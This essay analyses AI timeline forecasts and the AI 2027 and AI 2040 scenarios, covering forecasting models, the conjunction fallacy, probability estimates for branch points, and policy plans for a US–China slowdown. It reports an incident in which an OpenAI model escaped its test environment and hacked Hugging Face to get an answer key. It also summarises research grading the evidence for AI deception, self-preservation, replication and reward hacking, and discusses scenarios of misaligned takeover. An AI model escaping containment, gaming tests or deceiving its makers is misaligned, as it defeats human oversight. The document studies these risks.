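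Thomas Kwa, an outside researcher at METR, soon tested how much the new model still depended on its curve. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reported that changing just one of the new model's 33 inputs, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubted that anyone could estimate this input precisely, because time horizon is too poorly defined.

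Kwa then built a model with eight inputs that doesn't use time horizons. It tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do, and assumes that people still limit the speed of the rest. If AI does half the tasks, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 99 per cent, up to a hundred times as fast. The model is deliberately cautious, with no accelerating curve and no point at which AI does everything. Kwa's median for 99 per cent automation was still 2032. The inputs that mattered most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more capable AI has to become to take over more of the work. The date slipped past 2036 only if both were unfavourable.

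This is good evidence that the AI Futures Project's broad conclusion doesn't depend on its most controversial assumption. It is weaker evidence that the conclusion is true, because Kwa based his inputs on educated guesses, other timeline models and asking around. He also couldn't test the model against past data, since AI had automated very little research before 2025.

Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, calls for independent institutions to stress-test influential AI models as thoroughly as experts test climate or economic models.

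### From time horizons to coding speed-up

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed this to METR's revised measurements and to new AI systems that had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

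Of these two changes, only the shorter doubling time is based on measurements. Over ten equal doublings, cutting it to four months saves 15 months. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which saves roughly another six months, but nobody has measured how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo had already said in December that he was nervous about relying so much on METR's trend, partly because he couldn't tell whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or 100 years.

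By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had stopped relying on the time-horizon method alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagreed strongly about how much the trend would accelerate, and the answer could change the forecast completely. Titotal had made much the same complaint about the curve 14 months earlier.

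They added two other ways of setting the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

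This model is simple enough to audit by hand. Changing one input at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| An uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The dates span less than three years, whereas Kwa got a span of 21 years from one input of the earlier model. The threshold, which was a big problem with time horizons, now changes the date by only four months.

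The difficulty now is measuring uplift. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of the range found by a METR study, 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026. A survey there seven months earlier had given 1.25, and the authors use the rise as evidence of how quickly uplift grows. But the earlier figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo partly allows for this by choosing a slower doubling time than the surveys imply.

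The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, since the methods use different data. But the same three people chose the inputs for all of them and ran them through the same larger model. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

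Lifland and colleagues still disagree about when the automated coder will arrive. Assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, their medians were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was 2030 and Lifland's was 2070. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for the slightly more demanding superhuman coder had been 2028, and Lifland's 2030. Sixteen months later, both medians were back near those dates, but corrections, a new model and much new evidence had given them considerably better support.

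### From capability to effect

Even if these models become very good, they forecast what AI can do, while the scenarios describe what happens as a result. In his critique of *AI 2040*, Ngo argues that forecasts of a sharp takeoff go wrong in moving from the first to the second. Someone shown today's benchmark scores 10 or 20 years ago, he says, would probably have pictured a transformed world, perhaps one where AIs held enormous political power or white-collar employment had collapsed. In July 2026, he found the actual effects underwhelming by comparison, apart from AI companies' revenues. He argues that anyone who predicts a sudden jump in the power of AI should explain why the next decade won't bring the same gap between benchmark scores and effects.

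Ngo isn't sure what causes it. AI systems may rely more on memorisation than people do, so they look more general on tests than they are. Companies' work may include slow steps that AI can't remove. He leans towards a third explanation, that intelligence doesn't automatically lead to progress. He says clever, hard-working researchers have studied psychology for decades without getting much closer to understanding the mind.

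Kokotajlo replied that he has been predicting effects as well as capabilities since 2021, with errors in both directions. He had expected too much from AI-powered persuasion, but AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argued that using AI inside a company to speed up AI research is a real-world effect, and probably the most important one. Another commenter questioned the thought experiment, arguing that exam-style benchmarks, rather than time horizons, had misled people. He thought that people told in advance that AI could do three-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability would have guessed something like the coding revenue that companies actually earn.

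Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported quarterly sales so large that it is hard to argue AI has no practical use. The sales show that customers find AI worth paying for, but a takeoff requires AI to speed up AI research, which sales figures don't measure.

The evidence there is thinner. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. His figure is also a minimum, so it doesn't show how much of the eightfold rise in code did not lead to more research.

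Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has published a forecast in which coding ability advances far ahead of automated research. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, as long as the results are easy to check. But its author puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 per cent. Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder had been tasks that take a person six weeks, though at 80 per cent reliability and on METR's broader mix of tasks.

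Kokotajlo's point about research inside companies means that slow adoption elsewhere is a poor objection to *AI 2027*, which doesn't need AI to transform hospitals or law firms before the takeoff begins. Ngo's comparison with psychology is a stronger objection because it applies to research itself. If he is right, AI companies could produce many times more code and experiments without their AI systems improving much faster. To test that, a critic would have to compare the growth in coding uplift with the pace at which new systems improve, after allowing for how much more computing power went into them.

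## Estimating how likely the whole story is

A scenario can be based on sound models and still be very unlikely, because it needs many things to happen together. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, and usually makes it less so. Yet details make a story seem more likely to most readers, because they help them picture the events and see why one leads to the next.

### Why detail persuades

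The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). People commit it when they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known experiment, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

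Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. The suspension seemed over three times as likely when the invasion supplied a reason for it.

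Neither group saw the other's question. Most people who read a published scenario are in a similar position, because they haven't first estimated how likely its ending is on its own. An analyst who had never considered an invasion of Poland could reasonably have raised their estimate of a suspension after reading about one, but they should then have rated the suspension alone at least as likely as the invasion and suspension together. Similarly, *AI 2027* may describe a route to disaster that a reader hadn't considered. That is a reason to worry more about disaster in general, but that particular route is still less likely than disaster by any route.

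A year earlier, Kahneman and Tversky had described the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate easily imagined events as more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to win, though neither had learned anything new about the election.

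Asking for counts instead of percentages can reduce the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65 per cent of the answers. When they asked how many out of 100 men instead, the share fell to 25 per cent. A reader of a scenario can do the same by picturing 100 possible futures and asking how many of them include each event.

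### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a story requires eight independent events, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all eight happen is 0.8 to the power of eight, or about 17 per cent, even though each event is likely on its own.

Events in a scenario usually affect one another or share a cause. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate. If it is easy, each of the eight steps has a 95 per cent chance, and if it is hard, each has a 65 per cent chance. Someone who doesn't know which is true still gives each step an 80 per cent chance. But the chance of all eight is now the average of 0.95⁸ and 0.65⁸, which is 35 per cent. Each success is evidence that research is easy to automate, so after seven steps have happened, the eighth has a 93 per cent chance.

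Dependence between events can also lower the probability of the whole story. If alarming progress in AI makes governments step in, an early event in the story can make some later ones less likely.

An ending is also more probable than any single story that leads to it. If three independent routes lead to the same ending and each has a 17 per cent chance, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Backups for individual steps raise the probability even more. If either of two independent events is enough to complete a step, and each has an 80 per cent chance, the step succeeds 96 per cent of the time.

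| Assumption | Chance of reaching the ending |
|---|---|
| Eight independent steps at 80% | 17% |
| The same steps with a shared cause | 35% |
| Three independent routes at 17% each | 42% |
| Eight independent steps, each with one equally good backup | 72% |

The last two rows give the chance of the ending, while the chance of the original story is still 17 per cent. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals a copy of OpenBrain's AI. If a race between two American companies could have put the same pressure on OpenBrain, the likelihood of the theft affects how likely the story is but has little effect on how likely the ending is.

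### How a critic can misuse the calculation

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used this calculation to criticise it in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He called the scenario a house of improbable longshots and complained that it gave no probability for most of them. He wanted estimates for technical advances, such as making AI agents reliable, and for the political choices, the motives of future machines and the chance that people would not fight back. As an illustration, he supposed that the story depended on eight independent things, each with a 5 per cent chance, which gives a combined probability of about 1 in 26 billion. He concluded that the chance of the darker ending, in which human-like creatures bred by the AI have replaced humanity, was indistinguishable from zero.

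The result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent figure, which he called generous but didn't derive. Using 80 per cent instead makes the product more than four billion times larger. Independence is also a poor assumption for this story, because each AI system in it helps to build the next. Finally, he calculated the chance of a particular ending with particular creatures in it, but the authors warn about losing control of AI, which could happen without those creatures.

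Marcus also treats lateness in two ways, writing that one late longshot would push back the whole timeline but also that the scenario falls apart if any step doesn't happen. If a superintelligence escaped control in 2034 instead of 2028, the scenario would be wrong about the dates but right about the danger. Marcus doubted that AGI would arrive within three years but wouldn't promise that it would take more than ten.

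A critic can make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into smaller steps. If a critic splits a step with an 80 per cent chance in two and gives each half 80 per cent because that still sounds generous, the step's chance falls to 64 per cent, although nothing about the plan has changed. Each half would need about 89 per cent to keep the total at 80. A plan described in 20 steps at 80 per cent each gets about a 1 per cent chance, so this method penalises authors for explaining how their plan would work. A vague plan avoids this penalty, though it needs just as many things to go right. In his August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo objected to people who say that the world will "muddle through" with AI without describing what that would involve.

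The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn noticed this bias in himself. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his first reaction to *AI 2040*, that "too many low probability things have to go right". He writes that he had taken this to mean the plan was unrealistic, when the obvious explanation was that the problem is very hard and this is the best plan available. Mowshowitz adds that whatever happens will also include unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less believable. But he accepts that a good plan shouldn't depend on too many specific pieces of luck. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's co-authors, argues that this plan doesn't, because a partial or badly executed version would still help. If he is right, the plan has backups for many of its steps, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps as written would understate its chances.

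Marcus's complaint about missing probabilities still stands. The usual reply is that a story has to follow one path, as Mowshowitz says of *AI 2040*, and that the odds belong in the supplements. The AI Futures Project does publish them separately. Lifland and colleagues say they intend to update their timeline forecasts regularly, which would be hard to do inside a finished story. Marcus found the timeline appendix to *AI 2027* thoughtful, but he pointed out that only one of its three forecasts gave at least a 50 per cent chance of superhuman coding by 2027, and that the story needed other things to happen too. Supplements are a good place for probabilities, but they have to cover every event that decides the ending, and the main text should link to each probability where it describes the event.

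### The chance that governments adopt Plan A

Five *AI 2040* authors gave estimates of 3 to 15 per cent for the adoption of their plan. Rodriguez and Cox also report a range of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A "or something like it". The second range should be higher because it also counts plans that only resemble Plan A.

Kokotajlo's own estimate rose soon after publication. In the Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August 2026, host Kevin Frazier said that Kokotajlo had raised Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and cut Plan D, in which companies keep racing as fast as they can, from 30 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo didn't dispute the figures. Frazier attributed the change to an incident in July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. Kokotajlo said he had also been encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 AI company employees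 said that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate on this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition.

Kokotajlo lowered his probability for Plan D by ten percentage points but raised his probability for Plan A by only three. The remaining seven must have gone to other outcomes, such as a slowdown of a few months, sabotage of China's AI programme or a complete shutdown. He evidently took the news as a sign that governments and companies were less likely to race at full speed, but only slightly more likely to choose his plan.

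Adopting Plan A wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15 per cent, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The authors' individual estimates in Hamamoto's guide imply a 19 to 30 per cent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A. These figures conflict if every takeover is a total catastrophe, because catastrophe would then have to be at least as likely as takeover. They could be consistent if some takeovers fall short of total catastrophe, or if one figure covers any attempt at the plan and the other only a successful one.

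### Grading the evidence instead

For some events, nobody has a good basis for estimating a probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses plausibility instead, meaning how good the evidence is and which way it points. It grades 19 experimental studies of eight properties that published accounts of losing control of AI treat as necessary, but doesn't grade whole scenarios.

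Three of the researchers independently scored each study on whether its test measures the property it is meant to measure, whether it covers the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They scored each of these "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" makes a study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, depending on the direction of the result, mostly cautious scores make it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and mostly reasonable scores make it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The team then combined the studies of each property and checked how a stricter or more generous scorer would have changed the result.

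| Property | Studies | Judgement | Stricter scorer | More generous scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself to other machines) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
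| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring of its work) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
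| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The evidence for strategic deception keeps its grade even with a strict scorer, which makes it the most robust. The scorer's strictness matters most for situational awareness, where it determines whether the evidence counts for or against. The studies that found situational awareness can't rule out that a model recognised a test from its training data, and the only study graded "highly" found that models failed tests of situational awareness.

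Uuk and colleagues sum up loss of control as "weakly plausible", which they stress doesn't mean unlikely. The label is odd because, if all eight properties are necessary, loss of control can't be more probable than the least probable of them, and one is graded "weakly implausible" and another "speculative". The researchers decline to combine the eight grades formally because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact. Their overall label describes the general state of the evidence and isn't the result of a calculation.

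The studies also cover only AI systems released up to mid-2025, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face incident. No study got a "reasonable" score for how well its results carry over to real use. This may be impossible to fix responsibly, because the most realistic way to test whether an AI can escape is to give it a real chance to escape. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results.

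Grades like these are useful for deciding what to investigate next. A critic of *AI 2027* could use them to see that the scenes in which the AI deceives its makers have more experimental support than any in which it copies itself to outside computers. The grades aren't enough to choose between two expensive policies, because "weakly plausible" could mean a 2 per cent chance or a 60 per cent chance.

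### Estimating the branch points

Estimating the probability of a whole scenario is rarely useful, since most of the text could change without affecting the ending. It is better to estimate the probability of each branch point. The race ending of *AI 2027* has about four: AI takes over AI research, the resulting system has aims its makers didn't intend, the company carries on despite the warning signs, and nobody manages to stop the system afterwards. The estimate can leave out the exact year and the theft by China.

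The critic should ask about each branch point on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened, which takes care of the dependence between them. The first question needs a deadline, say 2035, so that a late arrival still counts. Two people might then answer like this (the numbers are invented):

| Out of 100 futures that reach this point, in how many does it happen? | Reader A | Reader B |
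|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research by 2035 | 60 | 30 |
| The system has unintended aims | 40 | 20 |
| The company carries on | 60 | 50 |
| Nobody stops the system | 70 | 50 |
| Chance of all four | 10% | 1.5% |

Reader A's total is almost seven times Reader B's. They differ by a factor of two on each of the first two rows, and by less than that on the last two combined, so they should start by discussing automated research and unintended aims. Both should then raise their totals to account for other routes to the same ending. They should also update the table as events unfold, because a step that has happened no longer lowers the total.

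Which of these estimates deserve more work depends on the decision they are meant to inform. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. They also note that a 20 per cent forecast gives little indication of whether a particular action would change that probability. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy.

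An official deciding whether to pay for devices that let the United States and China check each other's data centres needs to estimate how far the devices would raise the chance of a deal and how much safer a deal would make the world. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost in the single-digit billions. Suppose the official believes that having the devices ready would raise the chance of a deal from 15 to 18 per cent, and that a deal would cut the risk of catastrophe from 50 to 15 per cent. Paying for them then lowers the total risk by 3 per cent of 35 percentage points, or about one percentage point. The benefit would be the same if the chance of a deal rose from 5 to 8 per cent, so the official doesn't need to know whether Plan A has a 5 or an 18 per cent chance of adoption. But a sceptic who thinks a deal would cut the risk only from 5 to 2 per cent would expect less than a tenth of that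 benefit.

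## Testing a policy by writing out what happens next

The AI Futures Project gave verification technology a higher priority after trying to write a story without it. In 2025 its writers were drafting what became *AI 2040*, and they wanted the United States and China in the story to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder to reach if the two countries couldn't check each other's data centres, and that much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. So they added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, which they called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines.

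The published scenario also requires less advanced technology at first. In the first year of the deal, Hamamoto explains, the two governments rely on measures that are crude but easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training runs stop, although existing models can keep running. A complete halt is easier to verify than a limit, because any training that inspectors find is a violation. The pause gives engineers time to develop the better tools that a more permissive agreement needs.

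This is scenario scrutiny in the narrow sense, in which the writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. If a government could gain from a move it hasn't made, the writer has to add the move or explain why the government holds back. The history can be much shorter than *AI 2040*, and the AI Futures Project thinks even one page is better than nothing. In its October 2025 essay, it credits Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, with earlier work on using scenarios to find flaws in AI legislation.

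### Weaknesses that a story exposes

The writers were inconsistent because they recommended a policy that relied on technology they did not expect to exist. Their essay describes five other kinds of weakness, with deliberately simple examples.

Some proposals have almost no content, and the AI Futures Project calls these applause lights. A call for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" appeals to values that hardly anyone opposes. To turn it into a story, a writer has to decide which countries take part, who controls the computers and what happens when a member loses a vote. A writer who has answers can add them to the proposal, which otherwise expresses only approval of democracy.

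The essay uses retraining for office workers as its example of a bad analogy. Governments might offer it again because earlier automation created new jobs as it destroyed old ones. But a writer who describes what happens next has to say which jobs displaced accountants would take. They might move into manual work, or into work for which customers want a human, but there may be too few of these jobs, and automated researchers may soon build robots that can do the manual ones. The AI Futures Project concludes that retraining is a bad response to AGI. That conclusion assumes AI can do nearly everything, and it wouldn't follow in the modest case that Korinek and colleagues modelled, in which AI barely changes economic growth.

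A plan can also stop too early. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI. In response, the essay quotes a question from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, "Then what?" If America wins, China might declare a national emergency and set out to catch up within a year. America could spend that year sabotaging Chinese projects, seek a United Nations ban backed by air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy fast growth until the Chinese systems arrive. A strategy that ends at winning the race doesn't specify which of these a president should choose, and at least one of them could start a war.

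The equilibrium question helps writers notice when they have been too optimistic about incentives. A writer whose scenario has two rival powers sign a safety agreement can easily forget that both were racing beforehand and will probably look for ways out. "What if" questions reveal other hidden assumptions. The AI Futures Project suggests asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than expected, if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI arrived late enough for China to build its own chip supply chain.

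The remaining weakness is the hardest to spot from the proposal alone, because the policy may do everything its supporters promise and still fail to address the main danger. The essay's example is legal liability.

### Liability in the race of *AI 2027*

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Suppose Congress passes such a law for advanced AI in 2026, and OpenBrain then reaches the point in *AI 2027* where it can't trust its system Agent-4 and a Chinese competitor is close behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of it, but shutting it down would cripple the company's research and give up its lead. The law may have prevented some risky public releases by then, but the AI Futures Project doesn't think it would resolve this dilemma.

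Suppose, for illustration, that OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion and that carrying on has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 trillion. OpenBrain can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $100 billion, or 1 per cent of the expected harm. It would pay nothing if the disaster left no courts to sue in. If a cyberattack did $1 billion of damage, the same law would make the company pay the full cost. Liability therefore gives companies a good reason to prevent ordinary harms, but a very weak one to prevent harms far larger than they could pay for.

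A supporter of liability can reply that *AI 2027* is the wrong test. Someone who mainly worries about criminals misusing AI expects the courts to survive and make the company pay. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and thinks the two sides can then discuss which future is more plausible. It criticizes people who do expect a race and misaligned AI but propose liability anyway.

A supporter can also reply that liability is only one part of a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and says its method works best on large plans because a single reform will usually leave the ending unchanged. For a small policy, it suggests writing out the default future, inserting the policy and, if the ending stays the same, looking for a future in which the policy does matter. The writer should then ask how likely that future is and how much they had to contort the original to reach it.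 A supporter of liability might write a version of *AI 2027* in which an early lawsuit frightens OpenBrain into paying for better tests, and those tests reveal Agent-4's aims in time. That version isn't absurd, and a policymaker can question each step separately.

### Leaders who act against their interests

One reader of the essay objected that the equilibrium question is useless for a leader like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and incoherent export controls seemed to follow whim more than national interest. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump on national television, the reader argued, both countries' incentives would stay the same but American policy would change enormously. The AI Futures Project replied that it doesn't believe the world is in equilibrium and uses the question as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor goes significantly against its incentives, that counts against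 the plan but doesn't necessarily rule it out, because the writer may have a good argument that this president will be irrational in the way the plan requires.

This is a reasonable answer for plans that need somebody to act irrationally. But the objection also applies to plans that need everybody to stay rational, and asking the equilibrium question doesn't reveal that weakness. A deal that benefits both countries every year until 2040 would pass, though one angry president could still end it. To test for this, the writer has to ask at several points in the story what would happen if a leader quit the deal for no good reason.

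Another reader pointed out that every concrete scenario makes unstated assumptions about authority, such as who may decide, who can overrule them and who complies without being forced to. This reader thinks many policies fail because nobody has the power the story requires. The liability example has this problem, since no court in it can stop OpenBrain before the harm is done.

### What a pass is worth

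The test is only as strict as the person judging whether the events are plausible. A policy can pass because the writer assumed enough good luck, or fail because the writer couldn't imagine how it would succeed.

Writing a scenario can also mislead the writer, only partly because of the simulation heuristic. Making their views more concrete may leave people more confident but still confused about the parts they skipped. The AI Futures Project thinks outside reviewers can help with this. It considers anchoring perhaps the biggest risk, because the writer's best guess about the future may still be unlikely, and a policy designed around it may do badly in every other future. The essay therefore recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds, so even a grand plan needs to be tested against more than one scenario.

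A scenario also takes policymakers much longer to read than a list of principles. The PDF of *AI 2040* has 90 pages, and the team added a one-page summary for policymakers two months after publishing it.

### *AI 2040* and its alternatives

*AI 2040* is the largest use of this method so far. On its front page, the AI Futures Project suggests that such tests are rare because people who test their own favourite policy may discover something uncomfortable, and testing a rival's is a lot of work for little rhetorical gain. The project tested its own plan at length and wrote shorter accounts of four other courses America might take in 2029.

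In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed and spend at least 1 per cent of their resources on safety. They build an automated coder in early 2030 and superintelligence about a year later. The authors expect the companies to lose control of it. They also think that even if the companies kept control, a chief executive or president would be too tempted to become a dictator, and the risk of world war would be too high.

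In Plan C, the leading company uses part of its lead for safety work. It pauses reluctantly, its competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20 per cent of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China. A variant, C+, adds domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months. In Plan B, America sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. The two countries go from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president's advisers are offering a choice between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war. In Plan S, governments halt frontier development indefinitely.

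Eli Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if America attempted it starting in early 2029. The table gives his medians, as Hamamoto reports them, and the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen. Takeoff here means the period from the automated coder to an AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
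|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Counted under "other" |

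On these figures, domestic regulation achieves almost half of what Plan A does. Compared with racing, it raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 20 percentage points, while Plan A raises it by 47. The chance of a great future rises by 15 and 32 points respectively. A campaigner who trusted the table should therefore work on domestic regulation if the same effort would raise its chance of adoption more than about two and a half times as much as Plan A's. This may well be true, since domestic regulation doesn't need China's agreement, and it fits the authors' later suggestion that America might start with regulation at home.

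Sabotage also looks like a bad choice in the table. Plan B gives researchers more time than C+ but has the same chance of a great future and adds a high risk of war. The authors fear that politicians would adopt the sabotage without the slowdown.

The authors disagree about some of these numbers. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70 per cent, and Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20. That difference of roughly 50 points is slightly larger than the 47 points between the best and worst plans, A and D, in Lifland's column.

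The comparison is also uneven in a way the numbers don't reflect. Scenario scrutiny tests whether anyone can write a plausible story in which a plan succeeds. The authors wrote one for Plan A, but their stories for Plans B, C and D go badly, which shows only that those plans can fail. In Plan C, talks with China collapse because China insists on verifying the deal itself and America won't admit Chinese inspectors. In Plan A, America admits them because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, it makes only good choices in that story. The authors can reasonably recommend that America open its data centres, but they assume it follows its usual incentives in Plan C and not in Plan A, and that difference decides whether there is a deal.

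A supporter of one of the other plans could correct this by writing the best story for that plan. The day after publication, Larsen wrote that nobody had publicly worked out a rival proposal in nearly as much depth.

### How the deal could fail

The authors apply the equilibrium question to China. They estimate that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, and conclude that it wouldn't be worth attempting. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would benefit from the deal whatever happened to its secret project, because the deal slows America down. But China would get that benefit just by signing, so it is a reason to join the deal rather than to cheat on it. The calculation does, however, need an estimate of the penalty for being caught, because a government might accept an 8 per cent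 chance of dominating the world if that penalty were mild.

The penalty in *AI 2040* is losing the data centres that each side has built within the other's military reach. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. They also want AI to progress more through larger training runs than through better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

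The deal could also end without any cheating. The authors estimate a 48 per cent chance that it will collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years, which is about 6 per cent a year if the risk is constant. A deal made in 2029 would then have about a two-in-three chance of surviving intact until 2035, when the story's long pause begins. Hamamoto reports that Scott Alexander thinks the plan's biggest risk is collapsing because it moves too slowly. Alexander's precedents are mixed. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Inspections would also stop working once somebody could train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns.

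Although the authors concede that Plan S might be better than Plan A, they recommend against it, mainly because even a well-run halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so" into another race. But they estimate that Plan A itself has almost even odds of collapse or serious damage over a similar period, so durability alone is a weak reason to prefer Plan A.

Their better argument is about what the world will be like when the deal breaks. During a halt, alignment researchers have only existing systems to study, so they will have learned less by the time the race resumes. Under Plan A they study steadily more capable systems. Tom Davidson objects that those systems and the many new chips could also make the race faster, and Larsen takes this seriously enough to want a version of the plan with fewer chips. The published story can't settle this because its deal holds. Two short scenarios,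 one in which Plan A's deal breaks down in 2034 and one in which Plan S's does, would test the choice more directly.

### Making the test repeatable

Two teams given the same policy might write quite different stories about it. Two studies from 2026 replace part of the writer's judgement with fixed rules, but the resulting stories are much simpler.

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) tested whether the public rules of five universities in Western Australia could cope with increasingly independent AI. Its 15 scenarios cover five kinds of activity at three levels of independence. In one group, an AI first helps a student follow a lecture, then attends in the student's place, and finally represents the student in an appeal on its own authority.

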